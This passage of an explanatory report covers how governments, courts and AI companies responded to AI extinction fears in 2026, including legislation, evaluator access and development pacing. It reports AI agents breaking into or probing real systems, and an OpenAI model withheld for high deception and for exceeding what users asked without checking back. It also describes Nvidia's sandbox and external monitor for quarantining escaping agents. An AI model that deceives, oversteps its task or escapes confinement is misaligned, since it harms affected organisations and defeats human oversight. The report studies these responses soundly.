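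CBS News reported that, after Amodei's essay, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone the coming recess until Congress had passed safeguards. Trump refused to consider any safeguards, and made his remarks about a hoax. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Atlantic, says that his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, seemed open to regulation, while his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted the government to stay out of the way.

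Two Republicans in close Senate races, Susan Collins of Maine and Mike Rogers of Michigan, distanced themselves from President Trump. Collins called for balance, a position vague enough to fit almost any bill, while Rogers wanted a slowdown. Hashim and colleagues took both statements as signs that Trump's position was unpopular, which is plausible, since candidates in close races have the most reason to follow public opinion. Both lost in November, so neither will vote on AI bills in the new Congress.

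On 29 September, Trump had lunch with Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg and other executives, then signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with several of them. According to Lau and colleagues, the companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes the document's statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. When reporters asked why the companies should regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Robles (2026) reports that Vance praised the policy of working with companies instead of regulating them.

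On the same day, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order has no bearing on safety.

Meanwhile Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for incidents that threatened national security. Warner requested unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Cruz objected. Republicans blocked another AI safety bill the same way that month.

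Cruz told the Senate that he shared the concerns about safety, but thought the bill gave the board too much power and failed to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He also described AI as a race with China. Josh Hawley, another Republican, wrote in favour of mandatory testing the same day. The main obstacle in the Senate was therefore a dispute about who should hold power and whether states should keep theirs. Doubt about extinction risk may have made senators more comfortable with delay, but Cruz did not give it as a reason for his objections.

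Between 14 and 29 September, Trump went from rejecting new guardrails to endorsing outside auditors. Public alarm is one possible reason, with an election five weeks away. Another is the news, four days before the lunch, that OpenAI's agents had got into or probed US government websites. The companies also wanted an agreement, and a voluntary one could help prevent a law like Warner's. Trump's public statements don't show which of these mattered most, and he had not conceded that AI might destroy humanity.

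The commitments have since become a little firmer. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the White House created a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early December the force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say that, in effect, the administration now requires a model to be approved before release. If they are right, Trump's practice now differs a good deal from his posts.

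### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That is far more than the 21% who had put AI among their top five issues in October, but the exit poll grouped AI with data centres, and voters could call any number of issues major.

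Politicians seem to have responded anyway. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland made AI regulation central to his campaign to replace Chuck Schumer as leader of the Senate Democrats. "The Senate moves like a glacier," he told a news conference (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). His plan includes compulsory independent evaluations, liability for developers and a joint congressional committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

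John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men on 19 November, in a letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published. He named three priorities for the next two years: affordability, accountability and AI safety. The letter first cites young people's careers, families' energy bills and farmers' water, then turns to expert warnings of a catastrophic incident. Yet one of its proposals comes directly from the people who fear loss of control. Hickenlooper wanted the Senate to "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement" so that AI systems could not advance beyond people's ability to control them. He seems to have used the popular worries to explain why voters cared, while basing some of his proposed policy on the experts' worry.

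Several new bills do the same. All three of those that Hashim and colleagues compared in December would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they differ in other ways:

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities may grow |
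| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | A licence before any release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the clearest sign that warnings about extinction have affected legislation. It would let a government testing centre require companies to limit the growth of their models' abilities and maintain a set level of human oversight. That could stop a developer from handing all of its research to AI. A legislator worried only about jobs or children would have no reason to write such a clause. Amodei's proposals for pacing are an obvious model for it, although the draft's sponsors had been discussing an emergency power to shut models down since early October. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had proposed a stronger measure, a ban on superintelligence. Irwin (2026) reported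 their proposal on 4 September, before Coxon resigned.

None of this is law yet, and passing it would be difficult. Hickenlooper expected his party to hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Even then, a bill would need four Republican votes to reach the usual 60, and 11 to override a Trump veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage, so a bill passed in March 2027 would mostly begin to apply in September 2028. Schumer held a series of largely closed meetings on AI in 2023, when the subject was last this prominent, but Congress had still passed no major AI law by February 2026, as Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) noted.

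### Asking the courts instead

Some campaigners have gone to court rather than wait for Congress to act. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to halt further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

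If a developer responds to the suit by telling the court that its leaders exaggerated their warnings, it would confirm what Sacks and Newport say about its motives. If it stands by the warnings, it has to explain why going ahead with development is fair to everyone else. It could still answer that a risk can be both serious and manageable, or that a halt by five US companies would not stop others from creating the danger.

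The plaintiffs face legal difficulties too. Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under California's unfair competition law only if they lost money or property because of the practice. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by showing that it diverted its own resources to respond to the practice, which may help the non-profits. A judge might also decide that legislators should determine whether to stop a whole technology. Extinction is more central to this case than to any law described here, but judges are not supposed to be swayed by polls, so a win for the plaintiffs would be poor evidence that public pressure works.

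Florida has made a narrower request, asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. By contrast, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have proposed a class action claiming that the developers broke competition law by coordinating a slowdown. Three of those developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also face a suit accusing them of building too fast.

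### British parliamentarians and a missing bill

Extinction has been more prominent in British lobbying than in most American campaigns. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and won the election that July. ControlAI then pressed the government to keep its promise. Its staff briefed members of both houses of Parliament individually and asked them to sign a statement that repeats the 2023 warning about extinction and calls for binding rules. By December 2025 more than 100 had signed, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

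The British public seemed to support strict AI laws. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI paid for in January 2025, 87% of Britons favoured requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. However, the questions mentioned few drawbacks, and there is no evidence that many people would have changed their vote over the issue.

The government had still not published its bill when the number of signatories reached 100. Ministers talked about economic growth and did not generally deny that the danger was real. In February 2025 they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the Guardian reported that month that they had delayed the bill partly to stay close to the Trump administration. Much of Parliament's time for AI also went to a long dispute with musicians and writers over the use of their work to train it. There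 was more progress on children's safety that year, when websites had to start protecting children from harmful material under a 2023 Act.

ControlAI's campaign shows that politicians can publicly endorse a warning about extinction and face little ridicule. But signing a statement carries almost no political risk for a backbencher, and 100 signatures represent only about 7% of the members of the two houses. The ministers who controlled the legislative timetable had to consider that a bill might displease the United States and jeopardise the investment they hoped for, and in 2025 they chose to delay it.

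## How AI developers have responded

Customers, staff, investors, insurers, courts and the prospect of a new law can all put pressure on an AI company before a legislature acts. It is harder to tell whether public concern made a company more cautious. The Hugging Face attack alarmed OpenAI's own engineers too, so some of the changes that followed might have happened even if nobody outside the company had heard of it.

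### How public opinion reaches a company

Customers can change a developer's decisions quickly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users who were attached to GPT-4o complained, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. Critics had faulted the model for flattering people, so these users were, if anything, pressing for less caution.

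Staff have leverage because skilled engineers are hard to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from military drones. Google let its contract for the project lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

Investors seem to have influenced at least one product. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reports that OpenAI indefinitely postponed an erotic version of ChatGPT in March after investors and staff objected. OpenAI's age checks also made too many errors, so the investors' objections may not have been decisive.

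In the clearest example from the courts, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls the following month.

There seems to be no documented case of an insurer making a frontier developer change how it trains or releases models. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and two other insurers had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies. A developer without insurance has to pay for its own mistakes, which might make it more careful, but no insurance could cover extinction because nobody would be left to make a claim.

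Regulation affects developers most directly. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's new law and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). Officials can also influence developers through requests. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked the company to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with each customer approved separately, because of security concerns.

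Most of these examples have little to do with extinction. Customers and plaintiffs usually act over something that has already happened to them, which isn't possible with a future catastrophe. Non-profits are trying to get around this with the lawsuit they filed in November. For now, a company's staff and the government are probably best placed to press it about existential risk.

### OpenAI's August pause

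OpenAI had slowed some of its work before Coxon resigned or Amodei published his essay. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model learns to do tasks by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold.

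OpenAI said it paused because of the Hugging Face attack and because early results suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. That framework, first published in 2023, already called for safeguards during the development of such a model, so the pause was roughly what the company had committed to doing.

OpenAI didn't mention public opinion when it slowed AI development, though a company might not admit to being influenced by it. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) notes that Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate at the time. But Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that only days earlier Anthropic had insisted it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing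 to sell shares and faced much the same public. OpenAI's own explanation therefore accounts for their different responses better than public pressure does.

The pause held up work for two weeks, and OpenAI's new monitoring continues to take up computing power. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 17% less for the work (1 − 1/1.2).

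Even so, GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September, less than four weeks after the announcement. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. That week Altman told staff that rival laboratories might agree to a voluntary pause. A company short of computing power has some reason to welcome a pause, regardless of how dangerous it thinks AI is.

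### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back.

The timing of the announcement suggests public pressure. It came 16 days after Amodei's essay and a day before the executives' lunch at the White House. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* the same day, arguing that developers should have to document the safety of a major reinforcement-learning run before continuing it.

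The other evidence suggests that OpenAI cancelled the product because of the test results. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, whereas a company looking for credit would probably have announced it first. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, from early September, OpenAI had already described an alignment check that could block a model even from internal use. Cancelling a nearly finished product is also expensive, which makes reputation a less likely motive.

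The tests probably explain why OpenAI had doubts about this model, but not why it set its limit for deception where it did. Somebody has to decide how much deception is too much, and that person may be stricter when the public is frightened. If OpenAI published the scores of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same deception tests, outsiders could see whether the standard had changed.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the decision delayed OpenAI's next major upgrade by only a month or two. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. This is plausible, but *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the company as having released models "at breakneck speed" before then, with GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna all arriving in September.

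### Outside evaluators

Researchers had argued for years that a test just before release comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI already involved outsiders at the final stage, and told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that METR, Apollo and others had tested its o3 model before release. After September, evaluators began to work inside the companies.

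Amodei promised on 12 September that Anthropic would host independent evaluators, and the company began doing so about a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links the arrangement to both his promise and the voluntary accord the company had signed at the White House. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

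On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first assessment under close access. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had removed nothing from METR's October review of the company's risk report, for which METR had seen much less. Deeper access may therefore produce better-informed conclusions that outsiders are less able to check.

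In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger Gyges argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR itself discloses the social ties, and they haven't prevented it from publicly criticising Anthropic's risk report. The objection about access is hard to answer without a law.

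OpenAI has delivered less than it promised. Altman said in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says plainly that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, also with an agreed scope. The main terms are:

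| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
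| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire will publish some findings |

The restriction on Transluce matters because the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another unreleased model, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

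Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Transluce, one of the evaluators, has some protection because it takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for access the company refused.

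Public pressure probably had more influence here than it did on the August pause. Altman made his promise within hours of Amodei's, when attention to the danger was at its height. By November OpenAI was presenting the programme as a way to meet the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge, but he still welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. One simple explanation for the weaker promise is that alarm led to the pledge and OpenAI wrote the terms after the alarm had faded. OpenAI may also have had security in mind, since an outsider who can read everything is a risk.

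The accord is still voluntary. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have until the end of the year to hire auditors, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, but there is no stated deadline for auditors to finish their work.

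Zuckerberg, who had rejected a coordinated slowdown, acknowledged public opinion most directly. At the White House, he said that people had to be able to trust AI to do what it is meant to do, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). He could accept audits for that reason without believing that AI might cause extinction.

### Nvidia's safety software

Nvidia released its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September. Hong describes its two main parts. OpenShell confines an AI agent to an isolated environment and restricts its access to files, networks and passwords. Sentry monitors the agent from outside, on separate Nvidia chips, and can quarantine it within milliseconds if it tries to get out. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, said the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face attack if developers had used it early on when testing models. This is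 a seller's claim about its own product, and confirming it would require trying the same attack against the software.

Nvidia can hardly have built all this in the two weeks after Amodei's essay. The summer's incidents are a more likely influence, because they gave every company that runs agents a reason to buy protection. The platform also helps sell Nvidia's chips. Its release is good evidence that demand for safety can influence a company whose chief executive dismisses extinction risk, but weak evidence that the public's fear of extinction influenced Nvidia.

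### Leaving the companies

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reported that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's is only one account, but it is unusually relevant because outsiders depend on safety reports like those he oversaw to judge whether a model is safe.

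On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) urged people who care about safety to follow such examples. Resignations like these create public pressure more than they respond to it, though publicity probably makes leaving seem more worthwhile. Robinson left about a month after Coxon and may have been planning to leave for longer than that.

It is hard to say whether Bengio's advice would make AI safer. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving an organisation ("exit") from complaining inside it ("voice"). He warned that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which removes the most effective critics. If every worried researcher left OpenAI, fewer people there would object to releasing the next model like GPT-6.1. But Coxon drew far more attention by leaving than he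 could have by staying. The advice works best if departures slow the company down or persuade a government to act, and worst if the company hires less worried people as replacements.

### Reassurance

Other executives have treated public fear mainly as a communication problem. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, describes a 6,500-word essay in which Zuckerberg promised abundance for everyone, part of the same effort as Meta's advertisements. Wilkins, a harsh critic of the industry, complains that executives blame the backlash on a lack of "trust" that better messages can fix, when people object to data centres and to AI's effects on their lives. Better messages can't do much to win over people who understand the product and dislike it, though they might correct misunderstandings.

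A company can reassure the public about AI and also adopt safety measures. Meta, for example, ran its optimistic campaign in the summer and signed the White House accord in September. The two conflict only if a company uses reassurance to avoid safety measures.

Companies also adjust their language to suit politicians. Altman proposed licensing to a Senate committee, but two years later, with Trump in office, he told another committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. Americans hadn't become less worried about AI in the meantime, so he was probably responding to Washington rather than the public. "Pacing" is also a gentler word than "pause", which may help explain why so many executives could endorse it.

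### Has development slowed?

The best public data on the speed of progress come from OpenAI. In November its chief scientist published a record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each small piece of text that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

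In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, covering 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity, the number of equally likely options a model is in effect choosing between, has therefore been falling by about 14% a year instead of 2%.

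There is no slowdown in these figures, but they are a poor test of whether pacing works:

- The acceleration began seven months before Amodei's essay.
- OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.
- Pretraining a large model takes months, so a decision made in September might not affect the data until 2027.

It's also unclear how much faster AI as a whole has been improving. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong commenter gw argues that the sudden improvement is mostly catching up, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Two broader indexes of models' abilities don't show the same break in trend. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use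 longer outputs. If either account is right, a sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean sevenfold progress in what models can do.

Publishing the data may matter more than the trend. Pachocki acknowledged that it would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Anthropic responded with its own curve on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pachocki wants each developer to adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and to cross a limit only once it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees three drawbacks in using loss for this. One difficulty is that reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

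No company wants to slow down alone, and a scheme like this could help because each would know what its rivals had agreed to. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not specified the threshold or what a developer must do to pass it. Until the companies choose a number for the threshold, nobody can tell whether one of them has broken the agreement.
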